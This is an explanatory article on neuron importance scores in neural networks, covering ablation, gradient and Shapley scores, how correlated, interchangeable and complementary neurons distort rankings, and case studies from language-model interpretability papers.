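# Neuron importance scores and correlated neurons

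## What a neuron importance score measures

A neuron importance score measures how much one hidden unit of a neural network matters to an output or a task. Researchers rank all the neurons in a network by score, then study, edit or delete those at the top or bottom. The ranking is easy to interpret when each neuron has a separate function. In trained networks, however, several neurons often carry much the same signal. A neuron that matters can then score near zero, and the scores can divide credit among similar neurons in almost any way.

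### Neurons, layers and attention heads

An artificial neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function f. The result, a = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activation depends on the input. A layer is a set of neurons that take the same inputs and pass their activations to the next layer.

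In *Shannon observables*, Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to classify images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The network processes each image in five hidden layers and produces ten output numbers, one per digit. Three of the hidden layers have only five neurons each, but the network still classifies 95.5% of its test images correctly. In larger image networks, "neuron" often means a filter, a small pattern of weights that the network applies at every position in the image.

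Language models use a design called the transformer, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. Each layer adds to that vector through attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and an MLP block, which works on one token at a time. The MLP block's hidden units, after the nonlinearity, are the transformer's neurons. In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) write the block's output as a sum in which each neuron contributes a fixed output vector multiplied by its current activation.

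Results about attention heads may not carry over to neurons, because a head is a much larger component. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) studied a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with 336 heads and 250,880 MLP neurons, 8,960 per layer.

### What researchers use the scores for

Much of this work aims to find where in a model a behaviour is produced. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) used a benchmark of paired sentences that test grammatical rules. For each rule, it used 500 sentence pairs to select the top-ranked 1% of a model's hidden units, replaced those units' activations with average values, and tested the model on another 500 pairs. Performance fell by 7.88% on average. Replacing the activations of random units lowered it by 5.82%, so most of the drop had little to do with the ranking.

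Other researchers want to edit a behaviour once they have located it. Kavuri and colleagues searched GPT-2 large, a 774-million-parameter language model, for neurons tied to hate speech and to gender stereotypes, and switched off the ones with the highest scores.

In pruning, engineers delete the components with the lowest scores to make a model smaller and cheaper to run. A bad ranking makes the pruned model less accurate.

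### Used, informative, needed

A neuron can be important in three senses. The network may use it, meaning that later layers respond to its activation. The neuron may carry information about a property, so that someone who saw only its activation could guess the property better than chance. Finally, the network may perform worse without it.

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a unit in a language model that is informative but can be removed with almost no effect. Its firing tracks the difference between function words, such as "the" or "of", and content words, and on the paper's analysis the model does use this distinction. Yet when the researchers removed the unit's output, next-token predictions changed by less than 0.001 nats (a nat is the unit of log-probability under natural logarithms). The paper's explanation is redundancy, meaning that training had spread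 the feature over many units and the others sufficed. This fits the finding that removing a whole block of units did more damage than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

Gutknecht and colleagues use three on-off signals to illustrate the difference between being informative and being needed. If all three are copies of the answer, each one reveals it, and removing any one loses no information. If the answer is instead whether an odd number of signals are on, no single signal provides any information about it, but all three are needed to determine it.

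Because a trained network's weights are fixed, a spare copy of a neuron's information protects against that neuron's removal only if the later layers already use the spare. If they use just one copy, removing that copy hurts performance even though the information is still present elsewhere in the layer.

Experiments on a single component therefore prove less than they seem to. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) argues that a component can't be judged unimportant just because ablating it does no damage. In activation patching, the experimenter copies an activation from one run of the network into another, and a positive result doesn't show that the component is necessary.

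### Four families of scores

Ablation is the most direct test of whether a network needs a neuron. The experimenter overwrites the neuron's activation, reruns the network and measures how much worse it performs. The new value may be zero, as in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026), or the neuron's average over a set of inputs, as in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026).

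Gradient methods estimate the same damage without a separate rerun for each neuron. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as the activation changes. Multiplying it by the activation predicts the effect of setting the activation to zero, provided the output changes roughly linearly with the activation. To predict the effect of replacing the activation with some other value, one multiplies the gradient by the difference between the two values. The choice between zero and another value made little difference in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), where the two versions ranked the top 50 neurons identically and shared 944 of the top 1,024.

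The damage from removing a neuron depends on which other neurons are present, so another family of scores averages over many ablations. The best known is the Shapley value, a neuron's contribution averaged over all orders in which neurons could be added to the network. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues estimated Shapley values for neurons in small digit classifiers and for much larger expert blocks in a 56-billion-parameter language model.

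Activation statistics can be computed without intervening on the network. Researchers record activations over many inputs and compute, for example, each neuron's correlation with the output. They can also train a linear probe, which is a linear classifier that predicts a property from the activations, and use the size of each neuron's weight as its score. These scores can indicate whether a neuron is informative, but they do not by themselves show that the network uses it.

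### Choosing the output to measure

Every one of these scores depends on a choice of output. Accuracy, the share of inputs that the network gets right, is the plainest. The logit margin is finer. Logits are the raw scores that a network assigns to the possible answers before it turns them into probabilities, and the margin is the correct answer's logit minus that of its strongest rival. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution of probabilities before the ablation, p, with the distribution afterwards, q:

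KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln [p(y)/q(y)], summed over all answers y.

Suppose an ablation moves the probabilities of three answers from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first answer is correct. Accuracy does not change, since the network still picks the right answer. The logit margin between the first two answers falls from 1.25 to 0.69, and the KL divergence is about 0.027 nats. KL divergence also counts shifts in probability between two wrong answers, which may not matter to the task.

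Studies of language models often report loss (the negative log-probability of the correct token) or perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) instead of accuracy. These measures can disagree with accuracy. Mishra pruned attention heads from a 7-billion-parameter model using two different rankings. One ranking left accuracy 20.5 points lower than the other but gave a slightly better loss on the reasoning text. With three repetitions, the interval around the accuracy gap ran from −7.4 to +38.4 points, so this result is only suggestive.

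The evidence on the choice of tokens is firmer. A reasoning model writes out its steps before its final answer, and the steps usually contain the answer already, so the answer tokens are nearly trivial to predict and removing a head barely changes the loss on them. When Mishra removed 40 of the 336 heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 27.6 points lower with heads ranked on answer tokens than with heads ranked on reasoning tokens (95% interval 18.8 to 37.3).

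### Weight size and activation size as stand-ins

Weight size or activation size can substitute for all this with very little compute, but each captures only half of what a transformer neuron adds to the running vector. A neuron with a long output vector adds nothing if it never activates, and a tiny output vector adds almost nothing even when the neuron is very active. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) multiplies the two sizes for this reason. The product still measures only how much a neuron writes, not whether later layers respond or whether another neuron writes the same thing.

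Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, tested whether a weight's size indicates its importance in image classifiers (LeNet-5, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50) on CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet. What they call a neuron is a single connection weight. They set weights to zero one at a time, ranked them by the accuracy lost, and compared that ranking with the ranking by absolute size. The top tenths of the two rankings shared at most about a quarter of their weights. Unrelated rankings would share about a tenth, so size is only a weak guide to importance.

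The large weights matter as a group. Adding a constant to the largest tenth in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by 45 points, compared with 6 for a random tenth. When the researchers zeroed the largest tenth and retrained the rest for 20 epochs, accuracy did not recover. By testing smaller groups of weights in the two ResNets, they traced the lasting damage to a narrow band around the top 0.1%. Chen and colleagues report no rank correlations or variance estimates. They concede that zeroing one weight in a large network changes accuracy by little more than noise, which would push the overlap towards chance.

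How well the size of a neuron's weights reflects the importance of the whole neuron seems to depend on how the network was trained. Dixit and colleagues compared the average absolute weight of each neuron, incoming and outgoing, with its Shapley value for accuracy in MNIST classifiers of various widths. Without regularisation (a penalty on large weights during training), the correlation was near zero in networks of up to about 50 hidden neurons and rose in wider ones. Under L1 regularisation, which drives unneeded weights to zero, the correlation was high at every width. This makes sense if training has already shrunk the weights of the neurons the network doesn't need.

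The result is more extreme for attention heads. Mishra used weight size to choose which 40 heads to remove from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and accuracy fell from about 63% to 1.2%. Choosing 40 heads by the reasoning-token ranking instead left the model with about half its original accuracy.

Scores that follow a signal into later layers can do much better, at least for large components. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) scores components such as heads by adding up their interactions with later heads or MLPs. Within a layer, the rank correlation between this score and the rise in perplexity after a knockout averaged 0.72 to 0.96, depending on the model and whether the later components were heads or MLPs.

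There is also some support for using activation size as an importance score when tests remove many neurons together. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) selects neurons by the size of their response to an input. Switching off a selected 0.12% of all neurons cut performance by 23.5%.

Importance scores for single neurons in a language model are harder to check because the measured effects of ablating one neuron are unreliable. In Mishra's 1.5-billion-parameter model, the median effect was 0.000024 nats of loss, below the 0.0001 that rounding alone could produce. Rankings of the neurons from two halves of the data had a rank correlation of only 0.059, so no quickly computed score could match the ablation ranking.

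Small networks avoid this problem. In the digit classifier of Gutknecht and colleagues, setting one neuron to zero lowered accuracy by 2.8% to 16.9% on average, depending on the layer. They tested every neuron this way in the three five-neuron layers of ten separately trained networks, 50 per layer and 150 in all, and compared the drops in accuracy with six scores. The table gives Spearman rank correlations, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order.

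| Score | First five-neuron layer | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of incoming weights (L2 norm) | +0.36 | −0.25 | +0.27 |
| Size of outgoing weights (L2 norm) | +0.12 | +0.57 | +0.28 |
| Standard deviation of activation | +0.40 | −0.25 | +0.20 |
| Mean absolute activation | +0.24 | −0.20 | +0.29 |
| Activation times gradient (absolute value) | +0.21 | +0.20 | +0.30 |
| Information that only this neuron adds | +0.47 | +0.61 | +0.83 |

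None of the first five scores correlated significantly with damage in all three layers, and for three of them the correlation changed sign between layers. Part of this failure may be specific to this network, whose activations are near their extreme values for almost every image, so their size hardly distinguishes one neuron from another. Its layers also have only five neurons each, so the result may not hold for layers of 8,960.

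The score in the last row is the information that a neuron's activation adds about the digit once the other four activations are known, divided by the information that all five give together. Its correlation with damage, pooled over the 150 neurons, was 0.72. It is the only score in the table that accounts for information the neighbouring neurons already carry.

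## Correlated, interchangeable and complementary neurons

Two neurons are correlated when their activations rise and fall together over a set of inputs. The usual measure is the Pearson coefficient, the covariance of the two activations divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1. Jin, Yi and Huang (2022), in *Neuronal Correlation*, averaged its absolute value over every pair of neurons in a layer. In one set of their small networks, the average rose from about 0.22 to 0.4, and the networks with higher averages generalised less well to new data.

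The correlation coefficient between two neurons depends only on their activations, but whether the network can function without one of them depends on what later layers compute from those activations. Two neurons are interchangeable if either is enough for a computation, and complementary if the computation requires both. Correlated neurons can be interchangeable, complementary or neither.

### Five two-neuron networks

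Each network in the table has two neurons, with activations a₁ and a₂, and one output. Both activations equal 1 on the given input, except in E, where the second neuron is a backup that stays at 0 while the first is at 1. Ablation sets an activation to 0. The single damages D₁ and D₂ are the falls in the output when we ablate only the first or only the second neuron, and the joint damage D₁₂ is the fall when we ablate both.

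| Network | Output | Intact output | D₁ | D₂ | D₁₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | a₁ + a₂ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | min(1, a₁ + a₂) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | a₁ − a₂ | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| E | a₁ + a₂, with a₂ = max(0, 1 − a₁) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In A, the single damages describe the network accurately because they add up to the joint damage. In B, either neuron alone can bring the output to its maximum of 1, so ablating one does no damage, and a ranking by single damage places both neurons level with neurons that never fire. In C, ablating either neuron reduces the output to 0, so the single damages sum to 2 even though the output was only 1 to begin with.

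In D the two neurons have large but opposite effects, so removing both changes nothing. A ranking that keeps the sign places the second neuron below a neuron with no effect, although the second changes the output as much as the first. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that some attention heads in language models consistently lower performance. A researcher who finds half of the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones can therefore seem to have accounted for the model's whole performance.

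E has the same damages as B for a different reason. In E, the second neuron contributes nothing in normal operation and activates only when the first is removed. In B, removing either neuron doesn't change the other's activation.

Suppose that both neurons fire on half of all inputs and neither fires on the rest. Their correlation is exactly 1 in A, B, C and D, yet the single damages range from −1 to 1. In E, if the first neuron switches between 0 and 1, the second falls whenever the first rises and rises whenever it falls. Their correlation is −1, but they are as interchangeable as the pair in B.

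Correlation affects the size of the damages because it determines how often both neurons fire on the same input. We can compare the perfectly correlated neurons with independent neurons that also each fire on half of all inputs. In A, the average damage from removing one neuron is 0.5 in both cases. In B, it is 0 for the correlated neurons and 0.25 for the independent ones, because each independent neuron fires alone on a quarter of the inputs, and removing it changes the output there. In C, it is 0.5 for the correlated neurons and 0.25 for the independent ones, but only because the output is on twice as often when the neurons are correlated. The single damages in C sum to twice the joint damage whether or not the neurons are correlated.

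Measuring information instead of damage doesn't avoid the difficulty. When two neurons are perfect copies, Gutknecht and colleagues' score for the information that only one neuron adds is zero for both in all of the first four networks. These include A and C, where removing either neuron lowers the output by 1 whenever they fire.

### Interaction

One number captures how far two neurons depart from simple addition. Write v(12) for the output with both neurons present, v(1) and v(2) for the output with only the first or only the second, and v(none) for the output with neither. The interaction is

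I = v(12) − v(1) − v(2) + v(none).

It equals [v(12) − v(2)] − [v(1) − v(none)], which is what the first neuron adds when the second is present minus what it adds when the second is absent. This difference is 0 in A and D, −1 in B and E, and +1 in C.

The damages are differences between the same four outputs: D₁ = v(12) − v(2), D₂ = v(12) − v(1) and D₁₂ = v(12) − v(none). Subtracting the single damages from the joint damage gives

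D₁₂ − D₁ − D₂ = v(1) + v(2) − v(12) − v(none) = −I.

An experimenter can also start with neither neuron and put them in. The gains are then G₁ = v(1) − v(none), G₂ = v(2) − v(none) and G₁₂ = v(12) − v(none), and

G₁₂ − G₁ − G₂ = v(12) − v(1) − v(2) + v(none) = I.

When two neurons are interchangeable, adding both raises the output by less than the sum of the increases from adding each alone, and removing both lowers it by more than the sum of the decreases from removing each alone. In B, adding either neuron raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding both raises it no further. Removing either one has no effect, but removing both lowers the output by 1. Complementary neurons show the opposite pattern, with adding both having more than the summed effect and removing both having less.

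It also follows that D₁ − G₁ = I, so a neuron has the same score in both experiments only if it doesn't interact with the rest. Two careful researchers can therefore rank the same neurons differently just because one removed them and the other added them. The same algebra holds if "1" and "2" stand for any two groups of neurons that don't overlap.

### Taking components out and putting them in

Heimersheim and Nanda describe how researchers run the two experiments on a language model. The researchers choose a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour of interest, and a corrupted prompt, on which it doesn't. Noising takes a component out by copying its activation from the corrupted run into the clean run. Denoising puts it in by copying the clean activation into the corrupted run.

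B acts as an OR gate and C as an AND gate. Heimersheim and Nanda show that noising one input at a time finds both inputs of an AND gate but neither input of an OR gate, and that denoising does the reverse. They expect AND gates where a later component depends on an earlier one, and OR gates where components work in parallel, as with backup heads, which take over some of another head's work when that head is removed.

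Their worked example is a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one MLP neuron reads the mixture and raises the logit of "Prize". Noising finds everything involved: the head, the neuron and the representations of both words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean activation contains the result of the earlier steps. Denoising misses the head because the head isn't enough without "Peace".

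Automatic searches can also miss one of two interchangeable components. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) builds an OR gate from the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. This is the same function as min(1, x + y), the output of B. The paper tested three search methods on a toy transformer whose two attention heads formed such a gate, and none identified both heads. A search that tests components one by one deletes whichever head it tests first, because removing that head alone does no damage, and then has to keep the other.

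Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, combine the two experiments to sort the connections between components of GPT-2 small. They label a connection an AND input if only noising finds it, an OR input if only denoising finds it, and an ADDER input if both do. The ADDER case corresponds to network A. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses the same rule. The components are attention heads and MLP blocks, not single neurons.

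To check the labels, they removed either one or two connections into the same component and measured the change in KL divergence. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Removing two AND inputs did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER inputs did much more than removing one. Removing one OR input did little. That last result is close to guaranteed, since the label already means that noising didn't find the connection, so the comparisons between one removal and two are more informative.

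The labels also depend on how many connections each search keeps. If noising keeps many more than denoising, some additive connections end up in the AND group. To address this, Chen, Yang and colleagues kept equal numbers from both searches. This convention is reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee that every label is right.

They then compared the gates with the functions that an earlier analysis of the same task had found for many of the heads. OR gates took their inputs almost exclusively from components with the same function, while AND gates typically took theirs from components with different functions. One would expect this if OR inputs are interchangeable and AND inputs are complementary.

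The same search can credit different connections when it is repeated with a different random seed. Chen, Yang and colleagues ran each search with 30 seeds and counted the connections on which the resulting circuits differed. At 1,000 connections, circuits from noising alone differed from one another more than circuits from both experiments did. The gap was about 22 connections for the greedy search and about 90 for the search that learned which connections to keep. The researchers attribute the randomness to OR gates, where the input that is kept depends on the search order in the greedy search and on the starting values in the learned search.

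### When joint damage is less than the sum

By the identity above, I is positive when the joint damage is less than the sum of the single damages. Some researchers treat this as a sign of redundancy, but the network in the table with a positive interaction is C, where the neurons are complementary. The same happens in a chain where the second neuron only passes on the first one's signal, since removing either or both loses the whole output. In these cases the two damages "overlap" in a loose sense because the output needs both neurons.

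The choice of measure can also create an interaction between neurons whose contributions only add. Suppose the two neurons of A give a logit margin of a₁ + a₂ − 1.5, and the network is right whenever the margin is above zero. The intact margin is 0.5. Removing either neuron lowers it to −0.5 and makes the answer wrong. Removing both can't reduce accuracy further, so the damages are 1, 1 and 1, as in C. If the constant is 0.5 instead of 1.5, each neuron still contributes the same amount to the margin, but the answer becomes wrong only when both are removed, so the damages are 0, 0 and 1, as in B.

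Probabilities have a milder version of this problem. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on the starting probability. They prefer the difference between two logits, because contributions to a transformer's running vector mostly add up on that scale.

Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied the redundancy reading to a small transformer that classifies jets (sprays of particles from collisions) by whether they come from a top quark or from lighter quarks and gluons. They set the outputs of six important attention heads to zero, alone and in pairs, and measured the fall in the logit difference between the two classes. If one head partly compensates when another is missing, removing either alone does little damage, and the full damage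 appears only when both are gone. Compensation therefore pushes the joint damage above the sum of the single damages, as in E, whereas Rai and Ganguly reason that it pushes the joint damage below the sum.

Their strongest case is a pair of heads in the first layer, with a joint damage of 0.732 against a sum of 2.244. This gives an interaction of +1.512, which at face value points towards complementary heads. But the figure is doubtful, because the published sums for the different pairs imply that removing each head on its own does damage of about 1.51 and 0.73. Removing both would then do less damage than removing only the stronger one, so removing the weaker one as well would have to undo about half the damage. Complementary neurons don't behave this way. In C, the joint damage is as large as either single damage.

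The joint figure also equals the damage from silencing the weaker head alone. This is true, to within rounding, for all four pairs of heads in the same layer and for none of the pairs from different layers. The procedure would produce this pattern if it had silenced only the weaker head in each same-layer pair, so these four figures may not measure joint damage.

The other pairs are easier to interpret. When Rai and Ganguly removed the strongest first-layer head together with a head from a later layer, the joint damage was 0.31 to 0.44 less than the sum of the damage from removing each head alone. Their experiments show that the first-layer head's output affects the later heads, which would explain the shortfall even if the heads were not redundant.

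Rai and Ganguly also cite the similarity between the average outputs of the two first-layer heads (a cosine of 0.92, where 1 means the same direction). Averages over jets don't show how the outputs vary from one jet to the next, so this similarity doesn't establish that the heads are correlated, let alone interchangeable. Rai and Ganguly found better evidence of redundancy when they kept six randomly chosen heads and silenced the other ten. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of the classes, the full model scored 0.979 and the 200 random subsets averaged 0.869. Several subsets scored above 0.93, but others fell below 0.65. If quite different sets of heads can retain most of the full model's performance, at least some heads must be able to replace others.

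In *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026) apply the same rule to medical language models. They ablated a group of attention heads and a group of MLP neurons, separately and together. In AlphaMed-8B, removing the heads did damage of 5.557, removing the neurons 2.071, and removing both 5.822. The joint damage is 1.806 less than the sum of the separate damages, which they interpret as redundancy between the groups. But the identity gives an interaction of +1.806, and a positive interaction indicates complementary groups. Removing the neurons does damage of 2.071 when the heads are in place but only 0.265 when the heads are already gone, as expected if the neurons mainly process the heads' output.

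A floor could also produce these numbers. That explanation seems unlikely if the damages are logit margins, like most of the paper's other measurements, because other figures in the paper imply an average intact margin of about 27.6 for this model. Shreyas and colleagues stress that they have a single measurement with no estimate of its variance, so neither interpretation is secure.

Sign conventions make such mistakes easy. In the same paper, a harmful ablation has a positive margin drop but a negative change in accuracy, and Shreyas and colleagues warn their readers about the switch. If effects are measured as changes in performance instead of damage, every term in the identity changes sign, and a joint effect below the sum does indicate interchangeable neurons. So does a joint gain below the sum when adding neurons. For damage, a joint effect above the sum indicates redundancy, as with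 the block of units in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic*.

### Why correlation distorts importance scores

Correlation between neurons distorts importance scores because correlated neurons often have overlapping functions, observation alone can't distinguish their effects, and changing one without the other puts the network in states that never otherwise occur.

Overlap is common because neurons that respond to the same inputs give later layers two sources for one signal. If those layers respond to the signal only up to a limit, the neurons overlap as they do in network B. But correlation alone doesn't establish overlap, since the neurons in A and C can be just as correlated as those in B. A high correlation is a good reason to ablate two neurons together, but it doesn't predict the result.

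Observation fails most clearly when the two neurons are perfectly correlated. If they always fire together, B and C both output 1 when the neurons fire and 0 when they don't, so no record of activations and outputs can distinguish the two networks. Yet removing one neuron leaves B's output unchanged and makes C's output always 0. In A, the output a₁ + a₂ also equals 2a₁, 2a₂ and 0.5a₁ + 1.5a₂, so a regression can divide the credit between the neurons arbitrarily.

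When neurons are imperfectly correlated, the regression has a single best set of weights, but the data may determine them poorly. For two neurons, a correlation of r multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by 1/(1 − r²), which is about 1.2 at r = 0.4 and about 50 at r = 0.99. Correlations close to the averages that Jin and colleagues report would be harmless, but an average of 0.4 can include some pairs near 1. A neuron can also be almost fully predictable from many others together even if its correlation with each of them is low.

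Ablation settles the question by creating the missing case, in which one neuron is on and the other is off. If the neurons always fire together, this case never occurred in training, so training never corrected the network's behaviour in it. B and C differ only in this case, so whether a neuron counts as dispensable or essential depends entirely on behaviour outside the network's normal operation. Shreyas and colleagues express a similar reservation about their own ablations, which replace activations with averages that may be unnatural for the input. Weaker correlation reduces both problems. If the neurons fire independently, each fires alone on some ordinary inputs. The outputs of B and C already differ on those inputs, and setting one neuron to zero produces only combinations that occurred in training.

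## Removing neurons one at a time and in groups

Single ablation scores a neuron by how much worse the network performs without it. The experimenter works through the neurons in turn:

1. Choose a set of inputs and an output measure, such as accuracy or KL divergence, and run the intact network on every input.
2. Overwrite one neuron's activation with a replacement value, often zero. In a language model, do this either at every token position or only at the last one, from which the model predicts the next token.
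3. Recompute everything downstream of the neuron, with the weights unchanged, and measure the output again.
4. Average the change over all the inputs. This average is the neuron's score.
5. Restore the neuron and repeat the test on the next one.
6. Rank the neurons by score, and compare the top ones with neurons picked at random.

Each test removes one neuron and keeps all the others, so the procedure measures only the damage from removing a neuron by itself. That damage is zero for both neurons in network B.

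### Neurons that single ablation misses

Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, ran into this problem in networks that classify graphs, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. They found that erasure, another name for ablation, was a poor measure of a neuron's importance, and attributed this to the many redundant neurons that these networks learn. In one model, which predicts whether a molecule causes mutations, at least three neurons responded in almost the same way to nitro groups (NO₂), a known warning sign of mutagenicity. The paper gives no figures showing how poorly erasure performed.

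Xuanyuan and colleagues used two importance scores that don't require erasing neurons. The first multiplies a neuron's activation by each of its weights to the output classes and takes the variance of the products, so a neuron scores highly if its effect differs widely between classes. The second is the absolute correlation between the neuron's activation and the network's loss. Neither score depends on whether other neurons could compensate for a neuron's removal, so redundant neurons can still rank highly, but the scores can't show whether the network needs all three nitro detectors or just one. The variance score also depends on how training divided a function among neurons. If one detector were split into two identical ones with half the outgoing weights each, the network's output would not change, but each half would score only a quarter of the original.

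Large language models can behave similarly. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), masking any one of a set of critical neurons had minimal effect, but masking the whole set raised perplexity by several orders of magnitude. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) cites earlier experiments by Meyes and colleagues on a small digit classifier, where removing two neurons often did more damage than the two single removals combined, which is the pattern that interchangeable neurons produce.

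### Six neurons that promote a vowel after "an"

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, measured the effects of removing different numbers of neurons, from one to a whole group. They studied six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, that promote words starting with a vowel after the article "an". The neurons are in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. Given the text "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model predicts "essential" with a probability of 0.75. With all six neurons removed, its top prediction is "crucial".

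On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", setting all six neurons to zero gave a median KL divergence of 4.99 from the original prediction. Setting six random neurons to zero left most predictions nearly unchanged.

For the subset experiment, Shilov and colleagues sampled 100 prompts on which the group had passed the tests for necessity and sufficiency described below. They first ablated the other MLP neurons in the group's six layers, which have 86,016 neurons in total, except for four "always on" neurons, which rank among the most important on more than a fifth of all prompts. They then measured the mean KL divergence for all 64 subsets of the group's six neurons. The table lists the subsets for which they give figures.

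| Group members kept (by layer) | Members removed | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 0 | 0.06 |
| Any five | 1 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| 2, 8, 12, 13 | 2 | 0.65 |
| 2, 8, 13 | 3 | 2.20 |
| 5, 14 | 4 | 0.07 |
| 5, 12 | 4 | about 0.2 |
| 14 | 5 | 0.68 |
| None | 6 | 4.56 |

Removing any one of the six neurons raises the divergence by roughly 0.01 at most, so the six separate increases add up to no more than about 0.06. Removing all six together raises it by 4.50. A researcher who ranked these neurons by single ablation would conclude that none of them mattered.

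The layer-14 neuron is the clearest case. Adding it when the other five are missing lowers the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68, but removing it from the full group barely raises it. Even two neurons, those in layers 5 and 12, keep the divergence low without it.

These figures are for a heavily altered network. With everything else in place, other neurons in the same layers might compensate for a missing member of the group or counteract the group's effect. The test on 8,000 prompts shows some sign of counteraction. Removing only the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing all the MLP neurons in the six layers, except the four that are always on, gave 3.15. So when only the six are removed, some of the remaining neurons seem to push the output toward the wrong words.

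Shilov and colleagues call the pattern "redundant voting", meaning that the neurons make unequal contributions that can partly replace one another. Votes that simply add up could also produce it, because KL divergence, like accuracy, can create an apparent interaction. Let m be the log of the odds that the next word starts with a vowel. If the intact model is nearly certain that it does, and an ablation changes only those odds, the divergence is approximately

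KL ≈ ln(1 + e^(−m)).

Suppose m is 5 with the group intact and three neurons each contribute 3. Removing one, two and then three of them lowers m to 2, −1 and −4 and raises the divergence to about 0.1, 1.3 and 4.0. The first removal looks harmless even though each neuron contributes exactly as much as the others. So the experiment shows that the prediction can do without any one of the neurons, but not whether this is because their signals overlap or because m starts out larger than the prediction needs.

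Other groups have much less redundancy. Shilov and colleagues ran the same experiment on seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 that help the model copy a name from earlier in the text, such as the file name "Delta.exe". Removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so single ablation would easily find that neuron. Both groups had passed the same tests, so passing them does not indicate whether single ablation will find a group's members.

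### All subsets of 12 neurons in three small models

A logit margin avoids most of the distortion that KL divergence introduces. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) used a logit margin to test every subset of 12 neurons in three language models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. It is a single-author preprint, and the proportions it reports are rough because it used at most 11 questions per model.

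Each question takes two steps. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", the model has to identify the main character, Simba, and then his father's killer, Scar. Yavuz also ran each model on the first step alone, where the right answer is "Simba", and copied activations from that run into the run on the full question, at the question's last token. The margin is the logit of "Scar" minus the logit of "Simba", and the answer flips when the margin falls below zero.

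For each question, Yavuz picked the six neurons with the largest measured effects and the six ranked next by a gradient estimate. Twelve neurons have 2¹² = 4,096 subsets. Copying all 12 neurons flipped most answers, while copying 12 random neurons from the same layers never did.

| Model | Answers flipped by all 12 | Smallest subset that flips the answer | Flipped questions with two disjoint flipping subsets | Fit of additive model (R²) |
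|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons, median 4 | 3 of 10 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons, median 2 | 7 of 10 | 0.89 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons, median 2 | 7 of 8 | 0.84 |

The full group was rarely necessary. In 8 of the 28 questions that the full group flipped, copying a single neuron was enough. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that worked had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma.

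In 17 of the 28 questions, overwriting either of two subsets with no neurons in common could flip the answer. Yavuz treats these subsets as alternatives, which they are for someone who wants to change the answer. But the model keeps its original answer only if neither subset is overwritten, so in that respect they resemble the complementary neurons in network C rather than the spares in network B.

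Disjoint subsets are also more common when the original margin is small. Yavuz found them in 13 of the 15 questions with an original margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so this comparison is exploratory. The pattern is still plausible, because fewer neurons need to change when the model is already close to the other answer.

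The effects on the margin were close to additive. Yavuz predicted each subset's effect by summing its neurons' individual effects and multiplying by a constant. These predictions explained 84% to 90% of the variance for the median question. The constant was about 0.8, so a subset's effect was typically about a fifth smaller than the sum. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs departed clearly from additivity, although rounding noise of up to 0.5 logits could have hidden smaller interactions.

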